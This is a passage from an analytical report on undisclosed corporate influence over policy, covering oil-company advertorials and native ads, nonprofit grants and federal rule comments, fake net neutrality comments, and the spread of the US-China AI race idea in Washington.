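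Mobil put its name on these pieces, so readers could tell they were advertising, but not how far they departed from what the company's own scientists were writing. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents, including internal papers, scientific publications and advertorials from the Times. After allowing for doubts that were reasonable at the time, they found that 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did so, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

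Critics objected that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Exxon's employees had written much of the science, while Mobil had paid for most of the early advertorials, so the contrast might be between two firms, not between one firm's private and public views. The objection is fair for the pooled figures, and Supran and Oreskes answered it in 2020 with further documents. These showed that Mobil had also taken part in mainstream climate research before the merger, that Exxon had also publicly cast doubt on the science, and that the merged company continued to do so.

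Disclosing the sponsor would not have solved this problem. A reader who knew that Mobil had paid for a piece could allow for bias, but would have had to look through technical journals or obtain internal reports to discover that company scientists disagreed with it.

### Articles made by the publishers

Newspaper companies now often produce paid articles themselves. Large publishers run "brand studios", departments separate from the newsroom that write and design material for advertisers. The Intercept, working with two climate news outlets and The Nation, found that studios at seven news organisations produced such material for oil and gas companies between October 2020 and October 2023. Fossil fuel advertisers paid the New York Times more than $20 million in that period, including $13 million from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Those sums exclude the studio's own fees.

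Some of the spending goes to publications read mainly for politics. In the same three years Politico, which covers Washington closely, ran native advertisements for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, more than 50 times. It also sent 37 email campaigns for ExxonMobil and dozens of newsletters sponsored by BP and Chevron, and Chevron was the only sponsor of its daily energy podcast. The Washington Post, whose studio advertises its skill at "influencing the influencers", ran more than 100 newsletter editions sponsored by ExxonMobil in 2022 alone.

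Unlike a sponsored article, a sponsored newsletter is written by journalists, with the sponsor's name beside their work. The outlets that answered The Intercept's questions said their reporters are independent of advertising. The Intercept did not dispute this but objected that readers can't tell the two kinds of material apart. Nobody seems to have tested how either kind affects the congressional staff who read Politico. Oil companies evidently consider these readers worth paying to reach, but companies also pay for advertising that doesn't work.

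Oil companies still sponsor newspaper articles. Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher at Boston University, wrote in CAAD's *Previewing Native Ad Watch* (2026) about a series of New York Times articles that Chevron had paid for. CAAD is a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation. Amazeen also criticised a Times news article from March 2026 that quoted Pedro Linares, a Spanish professor, on the limits of renewable energy without mentioning that he directs a university chair linked to BP. The Times should have disclosed the link, but its omission doesn't show that BP influenced Linares's views. The 31 affiliated authors in Barnes and Bero's table raise the same problem.

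### Do readers notice?

Sponsored articles nearly always carry a label, so they conceal something only if readers miss the label or misunderstand it. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) tested this on a representative sample of 800 American adults in early 2017, in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*. Most participants read a real sponsored article about mobile banking, paid for by Bank of America, on a page designed to look like Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. A small comparison group read the same text presented as an ordinary news story, with a conventional ad in the middle.

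The researchers randomly varied the label. The wording was "partner content", "sponsored content" or a plain statement that the content was a paid advertisement from the bank. The text was either small and pale grey or large on a red background, and the bank's logo was either present or absent. Participants then said whether they had seen any advertising on the page and, if so, where.

Only 9 percent of those who read the sponsored version recognised it as advertising. Wording made the biggest difference. Recognition was 3.4 percent with "partner content", 9.8 percent with "sponsored content" and 12 percent with the plain statement, so even the clearest wording left about seven in eight readers unaware that they were reading advertising. The red background doubled recognition from 5.5 to 11 percent. A logo seemed to help too, though that result was less certain.

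The true rate may be somewhat higher than 9 percent. Some participants probably took "advertising" to mean banner ads and answered no, even though they knew the bank had paid for the article. A 2016 Georgetown University study, which The Intercept mentions, found that about two-thirds of people confuse such material with real articles, which would leave a third who don't. It's safer to conclude only that most readers miss the label.

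Younger and better-educated people were more likely to spot the ad. Congressional aides tend to be both, which may be slightly reassuring, but the experiment did not test them separately.

Publishers have little reason to make labels clearer. Readers who recognised the ad rated the publisher's credibility at an average of 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Readers who missed the label thought no worse of the publisher than those who saw a conventional ad. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that publishers have made labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers could recognise the ads too easily.

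The credibility result needs some caution because the researchers assigned labels at random but couldn't control who noticed them. Only about 65 people noticed them, and they were younger and better educated than the rest, so they might have judged the publisher more harshly anyway. Oddly, the same people felt more warmly towards journalism in general.

### Labels against warnings

The 2018 study used an article about phone banking, which reveals little about political persuasion, and did not measure whether readers believed it. In 2025, Amazeen and colleagues tested a more consequential article, ExxonMobil's "The Future of Energy", which promoted the company's plan to make fuel from algae. The New York Times' studio had made it in 2018 as part of a $5 million campaign.

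Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions* explains what the article left out. ExxonMobil's target was 10,000 barrels of algae fuel a day by 2025, or 0.2 percent of its refining capacity. In 2023 the company announced it was giving up on algae. By then Massachusetts had sued it for deceptive advertising and included the article as one of the exhibits.

The design is close to ideal for measuring how hiding a sponsor changes a message's effect. The researchers showed the ad to American adults in a simulated social media feed. One group saw it with the label "Paid Post by ExxonMobil". A second group saw it without the label, after a warning about misleading paid content in the form of an invented Facebook post by the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres. A third group saw the ad with both the label and the warning, and a fourth saw it with neither. A control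 group saw no ad and no warning. In total, 1,045 people took part.

The ad worked. People who had not seen it were the most likely to reject claims such as "ExxonMobil is investing heavily in alternative fuels like algae and farm waste". Part of this effect was learning, since the ad told people about an algae project that most had never heard of. But the ad also raised agreement with the broader statement that companies like ExxonMobil "are investing heavily in becoming more environmentally friendly", a claim that a project of that size doesn't justify.

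Alison Gold reports in the university's announcement of the study that the label more than doubled the chance that a participant would identify the material as advertising. But participants who saw the label were just as likely as the others to agree that such companies were investing heavily in becoming greener. This suggests that hiding ExxonMobil's name did little to make the ad more persuasive.

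That may be too pessimistic about disclosure, because most people didn't recognise the ad even with the label. Suppose a label raises recognition from 10 to 25 percent of readers, and everyone who recognises the ad becomes 20 percentage points less likely to believe it. The label then lowers average belief by only three points, which a survey of about a thousand people would probably miss. The result is good evidence that adding a line of small text does not help much, but it doesn't show how people would react if they fully understood who was talking to them.

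The warning worked better. People who had seen the Guterres post were less likely to accept the ad's claims, but still accepted them more often than people who had never seen the ad. Psychologists call this kind of advance warning "inoculation", by analogy with a vaccine.

Other research is less encouraging. Spampatti (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, tested six warnings and found "almost no evidence" that they protected people. The disinformation in that study attacked climate science and policy, while the Boston warning concerned paid articles, so a narrower warning may work better. The Boston participants also saw a warning from a well-known figure shortly before the ad, which ordinary readers would seldom get.

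Both remedies also have practical problems. According to Gold, the label disappears more than half the time when someone shares a native ad on social media. A warning has to reach people before the ad does, and someone has to pay for it.

### Delay and its other causes

The clearest record of companies trying to delay regulation concerns secondhand smoke. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified it as a known human carcinogen. Tobacco interests sued, and in July 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina annulled the agency's assessment on procedural grounds. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2002. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Federal Court Ruling Upholding EPA* presents the 2002 ruling as a victory for the science, but the court held only that the report was not the kind of final agency action that a judge could review.

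Local governments restricted indoor smoking without waiting for the courts. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact* reported in 1998 that hundreds of places had done so since the EPA's report, and that California had banned smoking even in bars. These restrictions suggest that the industry's campaign to make the science look unsettled was not decisive everywhere.

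The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, proposed strict limits on indoor smoking in 1994 and withdrew the proposal in 2001. Meanwhile, tobacco companies argued against workplace restrictions using the 16 Cities Study, which the Center for Indoor Air Research had funded. The study reported low average exposure in "smoking workplaces", but it counted workplaces that confined smoking to certain areas or where no one smoked. Researchers later reanalysed the data and found that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

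The payment, the message and the seven years without a federal rule are all on record, but the link between them is still uncertain. The agency explained its withdrawal by saying that many states, cities and employers had already acted. Jobs also mattered, and the lead plaintiff against the EPA was a cooperative of tobacco growers. A member of Congress from a tobacco-growing district had good reason to oppose new rules even without reading any industry-funded reviews.

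The effect of oil companies' advertising is even harder to separate from other causes. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Mobil had been publishing its advertorials for 27 years by then, and they may have helped make climate policy seem rash. But the resolution's stated grounds were the cost and the exemption, and senators from states that mined coal or built cars could see for themselves which jobs were at risk. Because the vote was unanimous, there are also no dissenting senators to compare with the rest.

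The Boston University experiment can't fill this gap. Arunima Krishna, a co-author, considers native ads an attempt to "stifle any regulatory impetus to climate action", but participants assessed claims about how green ExxonMobil is, and someone might come to think better of the company and still want a carbon tax.

Fuel prices can also block climate policy without advertising. Oil and gas prices jumped after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and governments facing such increases have a reason to avoid making energy more expensive. In December 2018, the French government abandoned a planned fuel tax increase after weeks of protests started by drivers angry about fuel costs.

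## Corporate grants, advocacy groups and the text of federal rules

Congress often writes laws in broad terms and leaves the details to federal agencies. Much of the argument over those details takes place in written comments that the agencies publish, so companies' attempts to influence the rules leave a better record than Mobil's advertorials did. Some of the charities and campaign groups that also comment have received grants from the same companies. Economists have matched the comments with the grants to test whether the money changes what these groups tell an agency, and whether the agency then pays more attention to the company.

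### Notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how federal agencies make rules. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. It must consider the comments, and it publishes the final rule with its reasons and its response to the comments. The agency doesn't have to follow them, but people can challenge the rule in court on the basis of comments they filed, so officials have good reason to answer serious objections.

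Companies value charities as allies because officials know that a company's comment serves its own interests, while a charity that makes the same point appears to have nothing to gain. Varied support seems to help in Congress too. Chicago Booth's *Lobbying’s Secret Frontier* describes a study by Geoff Lorenz of the University of Nebraska, who examined 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill when its supporters represented a wider range of interests than its opponents did, but the size of the coalition made no clear difference.

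### Matching grants to comments

For *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues collected comments that organisations submitted on federal rules between 2003 and 2016, through the website most federal agencies use. They started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500, and found charitable foundations linked to 532 of them. Foundations must list every grant above $5,000 on their tax returns. Among the companies, 892 had commented on at least one rule, as had about 11,000 of the nonprofits that received grants.

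The tax returns are public, so these grants aren't legally secret. But the returns don't give the recipients' tax numbers, and a foundation's name may not reveal which company is behind it, so an official who wanted to check one comment would have to search several databases. Donations that companies or their executives make directly, rather than through a foundation, don't appear in the data. A company intent on hiding a gift would probably make it in one of these ways, so the study may miss the most deliberate concealment.

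A company and a nonprofit it funds can comment on the same rule simply because they share an interest in it. A drug company's foundation might give to health charities, for example, and both the company and the charities might comment on health rules. To account for this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself in other years, a method called firm-grantee fixed effects. This removes the effect of the pair's permanent shared interests, so they could test whether the two commented on the same rule more often around the time of a grant. They counted a grant as "recent" if it was made in the same calendar year as the comment or the year before.

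| What the comparison adjusts for | Increase in the chance of commenting on the same rule after a recent grant |
|---|---|
| Year only | 1.167 percentage points |
| Year, and how active each company and nonprofit generally is | 0.727 points |
| Year, and each pair's own average | 0.133 points |
| Each pair's average, and each company's and nonprofit's activity that year | 0.080 points |

Bertrand and colleagues prefer the estimate of 0.133 percentage points. Across all possible pairs, a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule in 0.175 percent of years, or about 1 in 570. Adding 0.133 points raises that to about 0.31 percent, or 1 in 325. This 76 percent increase is the study's headline result.

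The 76 percent figure is probably too high for pairs that had grants, because the 0.175 percent baseline includes many companies and nonprofits that had nothing to do with each other. The first row of the table implies that pairs with a recent grant commented together in roughly 1.3 percent of years, and an extra 0.133 percentage points is an increase of about a tenth over that rate. Most of the overlap between companies and their grantees seems to come from lasting ties or shared interests. But the method can't detect the effect of steady funding, because a group that receives a cheque every year has no unfunded years for comparison.

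The timing suggests that grants matter. In the strictest version of the analysis, grants made the year before a comment were associated with companies and groups commenting together, but grants made the year after were not. If companies were simply friendly with these groups, or were rewarding them afterwards, the later grants should have shown an association too.

For about one in ten of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented on the same rule. The researchers estimate that companies gave about $250 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what the companies spent on lobbying the agencies in the study. Much of that money presumably paid for ordinary charitable work. But the link between grants and comments was much stronger for the rules that drew the most attention from nonprofits, where companies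 would have the most reason to want allies.

### What the groups wrote

In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for better access to housing and credit for minorities and poorer families. The next year both commented on a rule that would make lenders keep 5 percent of the risk on the mortgages they issued, unless the mortgages were especially safe. Both wanted a looser definition of "safe". Bank of America warned that some borrowers would be unable to get a loan, and Greenlining objected that a 20 percent down payment would shut out a generation of first-time buyers.

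Greenlining told Chicago Booth that funding had never influenced its advocacy, and that when banks' comments resemble its recommendations, this is evidence that it has persuaded the banks. Greenlining had an obvious reason to say this, but the second point is fair, because no measure of similarity can establish who influenced whom.

Bertrand and colleagues measured the similarity of tens of thousands of pairs of comments. They converted each comment into a list of numbers based on its words, giving more weight to words that few other comments used. They then condensed the lists using latent semantic analysis, a technique based on which words tend to occur together. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the smaller the angle between two arrows, the more alike the comments are.

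When a company had recently given a nonprofit a grant, their comments were more similar than usual for that pair, by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average pair of comments from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The estimate is uncertain and not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A comparison that doesn't hold the pair constant gives a smaller but more certain estimate of 4.7 percent of a standard deviation, but companies may have given money to groups that already wrote about the same things.

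Two comments can use the same words and disagree, so the researchers also used a standard list of negative words to compare how negative the comments were. They found no sign that grantees used their donors' vocabulary to oppose them, but the comments weren't any closer in tone after a grant either. The evidence that grantees raise the same subjects as their donors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they move to the same side.

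### What the agencies wrote

The study's third finding is that an agency's discussion of a final rule was closer to a company's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation, when a recent grantee of the company had also commented on the rule. On a bell curve, that is a move from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The study compared companies that commented on the same rule and adjusted for each company's usual similarity to agency discussions.

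Agencies that regularly name commenters also named these companies about a third more often. Across all agencies, the effect was much smaller and not always statistically significant.

A company that cares a lot about a rule may enlist a grantee and also hire better lawyers, write a longer comment and send more lobbyists. Bertrand and colleagues adjusted for what each company spent on lobbying the agency, and the result barely changed, which makes lobbying a less likely explanation. But the lobbying records don't show which rule the lobbyists were working on, and nobody records a company's overall effort.

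The discussion is also separate from the rule. The researchers couldn't use the rule's binding text, because its legal language is so unlike the comments and an important change may be a single word. Sometimes the rule does change along with the discussion. Wells Fargo complained that a proposed limit on banks' speculative trading would force it to justify trades one at a time. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a Wells Fargo grant, also objected that the rule was too complex. The regulators replaced the phrase that had caused the confusion, but they attributed the complaint to "a number of commenters", so the grant may have made no difference.

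Such changes are probably the exception. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cite comments to reject them, which helps them defend the rule in court. Bertrand and colleagues cautiously conclude that "at the very least" the company gets more of the regulator's attention.

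### Two explanations for the pattern

Bertrand and colleagues suggest that companies may be paying groups to express a view ("comments-for-sale") or funding groups that already hold it ("comments facilitation").

Some cases fit the first reading very well. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. The company doubled its donations in 2014 while it was pressing state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals. The conference filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The regulators cited those comments in their ruling and cut the efficiency goals by 90 percent. The conference's director later acknowledged that the money had depended on supporting the utilities. The evidence here is more complete than anything in the tobacco or oil files, although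 the regulators might have sided with the utility anyway.

Companies can also punish dissent. After the NAACP's St Louis branch criticised coal in comments to the EPA, Peabody Coal stopped its regular donations. When the branch president asked why, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends".

An internal budget document from Mobil's foundation supports the other reading. For most of the grants planned for 1994, it included a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil". The foundation proposed $15,000 for a research station in Bermuda because one of the station's scientists already had findings that were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities" and might influence regulation in Mobil's favour.

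The statistics can't show which kind of case is typical. Bertrand and colleagues point out that comments grew more alike even in comparisons restricted to one agency, one industry and one type of nonprofit. If no group changed its views, companies would have to have funded groups just as a subject they agreed on came up, which the researchers find somewhat implausible. But the groups may be responsible for the timing, since a charity that plans to work on mortgage rules next year will naturally ask for money from a bank that cares about those rules.

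### How hidden grants mislead an official

An official can obviously make mistakes if comments are for sale, but can also make them when every group is sincere, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an official thinks a proposed change is equally likely to be good or bad, so the odds that it is good are 1 to 1. Three groups write in to support it. The official assumes that they judged the change independently, and that each was twice as likely to support it if it was good as if it was bad. Each comment doubles the odds, to 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1. The official is now about 89 percent confident that the change is good.

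But suppose a company funded two of the groups because they would support the change whether it was good or bad. Their comments are then no evidence that the change is good. Only the third comment should count, so the correct odds are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent.

Groups that always take the same side are an extreme case. Suppose instead that the company can choose from ten groups with good judgement, none of which can afford to comment without help. Each would support a good change 60 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time. The company finds two that honestly agree with it and pays for their comments. It will find at least two supporters more than 99 percent of the time if the change is good, but also 85 percent of the time if it is bad. The two comments should therefore raise the odds that the change is good by a factor of about 1.2, but the official thinks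 they raise them by a factor of four. Together with the unfunded comment, they justify odds of about 2.3 to 1.

Bertrand and colleagues argue that disclosing the grants would help. A Monsanto executive seems to have accepted their reasoning in a 2010 email about funding outside advocates, which said the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" to avoid harming the information's credibility.

However, the calculation treats a group's support only as testimony. If a grant allowed a poor organisation to submit a new study or a cost estimate that officials could check, the agency would be better informed. An official who ignored every group with corporate funding would lose that information.

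The same problem could affect AI policy. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies control AI policy through comments alone. But they classified commenters by type of organisation, so a charity would count as civil society whether its grant came from an AI company or from a philanthropist worried about AI.

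### Fake comments on net neutrality

Broadband companies tried to show public support on a much larger scale in 2017. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies extra for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of them fake, according to a 2021 report by New York's attorney general, summarised by the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021).

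Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. The group's members included AT&T, Comcast, Charter and CenturyLink, but the attorney general's report doesn't identify which companies paid (Common Dreams, 2021). According to internal documents, the goal was to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

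The organisers hired six marketing companies to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The companies invented the responses instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake* describes one firm that claimed its online ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database, and most of the rest from a campaign it had worked on a year earlier.

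Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though the organisers ignored warning signs and hid the industry's involvement. The companies seem to have paid for undisclosed advocacy by real people but received forgeries. Only contractors paid penalties. Three agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in 2021, and three others settled for $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

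The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments supporting repeal probably had little to do with it. Even more fake comments supported net neutrality. One 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of them under false names, and an unknown source submitted another 1.6 million. In letters to senators in January 2018, Pai wrote that the agency doesn't decide by "tallying the comments" and had not relied on or cited those that merely stated a position (FCC, 2018). He had good reason to say this, since critics wanted to discredit the decision, but his account fits earlier research, cited by Tran and colleagues, which found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

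Pai also told the senators that the FCC gives no extra weight to a comment because of who submitted it. If every agency worked that way, paying a respected charity to comment would be as useless as forging a million signatures. Bertrand and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that agencies in general do.

The FCC published its plan to repeal the rules in May 2017, before the millions of comments on it came in, so the campaign can't have given Pai the idea. The campaign may have made the repeal easier to defend in Congress, where members also received fake constituent letters, but there is no good evidence that it changed any votes there.

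## How the idea of an AI race with China took hold in Washington

As with net neutrality, the industry's campaigns can explain at most part of the idea's spread, because officials in Washington were worrying about China's AI years before AI companies and their investors set up large political funds. Some of the people who first warned about China's AI stood to make money from the concern, but others supported policies that cost American companies sales.

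### China's plan and the first warnings

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Companies that sell to the military responded quickly. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared AI competition with China to the space race. The article was native advertising, like the one about algae that ExxonMobil bought from the New York Times.

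In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI privately warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The officials knew whom Altman worked for and could discount what he said, much as the Admiralty had discounted Mulliner's warnings about Krupp.

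Two military suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Both companies stood to gain from a larger budget, but they argued for it openly, and the Pentagon was already raising the subject itself. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

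People began using China as an argument against regulation early on, as Mark Zuckerberg did before the Senate in 2018. The same year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the dangers of race talk. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, cites their warning but says that, in practice, an AI race had "long since established itself".

### Eric Schmidt and the national security commission

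Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon.

In November 2019 Schmidt and his vice-chair, Robert Work, told Congress in an interim report that AI "cannot be separated from emerging strategic competition with China". In their final report, in March 2021, they said China's progress "should concern all Americans". The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In *Joint Written Testimony* (2021), Schmidt, Work and colleagues told two House committees that the commissioners included business executives, so Congress knew industry had a part in the advice.

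The public knew much less about the chairman's finances. When Schmidt joined the commission, he had a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners. The government withheld all of it when releasing records under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022). Winters was a lawyer at EPIC, a privacy group that sued and won a court order requiring the commission to open its meetings and records. Without the disclosure, readers of the commission's reports could not check Schmidt's investments for conflicts of interest, although officials could.

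Winters lists several of Schmidt's financial interests. Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military and has won government contracts. He had also invested in the AI company Abacus.AI and owned 20 percent of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. The list dates from April 2022, six months after the commission closed, and doesn't include the dates of his investments, so it is only a rough guide to what he owned as chairman.

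In 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission, a nonprofit that he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found the investment in tax filings and described it in April 2024 in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. Hillhouse had invested in many Chinese AI companies, including one whose facial recognition technology Chinese police use. In 2021 the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" in a discussion of the competition the West faced.

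The watchdog also obtained emails from September 2019 in which one of Schmidt's private staff asked the commission's employees to suggest people Schmidt could meet in China "in a personal capacity". A research director replied that they would be "happy to help out". Federal ethics rules bar officials like Schmidt from using government staff for personal business. The emails don't show whom the employees suggested, and the Tech Transparency Project says only that the request may have broken the rules.

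Schmidt flew to China that November, two weeks after the interim report. He met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and investors in Chinese AI companies. According to a summary that Tsinghua University published, he told Fu that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and "should allow China to develop artificial intelligence technology and applications". The part about competition matches what he was telling Congress, but the rest is harder to reconcile with his commission's later call for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

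When the watchdog asked for comment, Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, declined, and his private venture, Schmidt Futures, didn't reply.

Schmidt's Chinese investment is embarrassing, but it's a poor explanation for his warnings. Export controls that held back Chinese AI would, if anything, have made the investment less valuable, and any profit belonged to a nonprofit. His American holdings are a more plausible motive, since a company like Rebellion Defense would benefit if the Pentagon spent five times as much on AI. But nobody has shown that anyone paid Schmidt to hold his views or that he changed them to suit his portfolio. Schmidt disclosed his conflict of interest to the government, which kept it from the public, so his case differs from that of an influencer who takes a hidden payment.

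Schmidt's influence outlasted the commission, which closed in October 2021. He founded the Special Competitive Studies Project that month, and it hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff. According to Winters, Politico found in 2022 that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of officials in the White House science office, including its chief of staff. Schmidt also moved from calling for government spending to opposing regulation. In December 2021 he asked, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens", and warned that rules would slow American companies while China pressed ahead. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a later statement to senators, he introduced his think tank as a "nonpartisan, nonprofit" organisation.

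The commission said in September 2021 that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills". That is its own estimate, but Congress had asked for the recommendations and some became law. The evidence that the message influenced policy is therefore stronger here than in most of the earlier cases, but evidence linking Schmidt's money to the message is missing.

### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this a decisive shift because the controls directly targeted the computing power behind the most capable AI systems.

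Few of the people who designed the controls seem to have had a commercial stake in them. WIRED traced much of the work to officials who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also served on Schmidt's commission. CSET's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links to Anthropic. Transformer, which reports these connections, discloses that its own main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

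The controls divided the industry. Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, lost sales and called export controls "misguided". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter controls. His company would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though he had also argued for years that powerful AI would be dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian state. Anyone claiming that "the AI industry" invented the race would have to explain why its members wanted opposite policies.

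### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI to the attention of many more legislators. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined these hearings for signs of industry influence.

Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She recorded each witness's affiliation, then used thematic analysis, which involves labeling passages by the idea they express and grouping the labels into broader themes. She found three ideas that company witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI promotes American values against foreign rivals. She calls the last "AI nationalism".

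Several company witnesses described AI to senators as a contest between countries. Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake detection company, warned against "adopting the Chinese model approach" and praised the market-driven American approach. William Dally of Nvidia wanted senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Amodei told the subcommittee that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. But he also said that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, as Abiri notes in his collection of statements about the AI race.

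Senators used similar language. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said China was insisting its AI "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party", and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open societies.

The order of Leach's examples doesn't support her claim that senators took up this theme after industry witnesses had laid it out. Coons spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Their shared language also isn't evidence of who persuaded whom. Coons could have picked up the idea from an earlier company briefing, from Schmidt's commission or from reading about China, and the witnesses may have been telling senators what they already wanted to hear.

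The witness list was also less one-sided than Leach suggests. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her table puts only eight of the 21 solely in that category. Others, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had publicly called for a pause in AI development. She gives representative quotations without counts, so readers can't tell how often China came up compared with jobs, privacy or elections. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, cited a commercial "gold rush" as the reason a pause wasn't going to happen.

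### DeepSeek and the change of president

In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Donald Trump took office the same day and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 proved the president "was right to rescind the Biden EO". R1 was released on the same day as the rescission, so it can't have prompted the decision, but it gave the administration a powerful justification. The day after the release, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". This was open advertising by a company that sold AI services to the Pentagon.

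Amodei drew a different lesson from R1 and argued for stronger chip controls. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market after earlier restrictions. To Amodei, this showed that chips still mattered, while opponents of the controls could say that DeepSeek had managed without the best ones. Amodei ran an American AI company, and Sacks, a venture capitalist, had investments in several. Each man's interpretation suited his commercial interests and existing opinions.

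### The case that the race is a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, makes the best-known case against the race claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the story of two countries racing to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and in important ways still is one (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he thinks almost everyone who describes this one is American or linked to American organisations.

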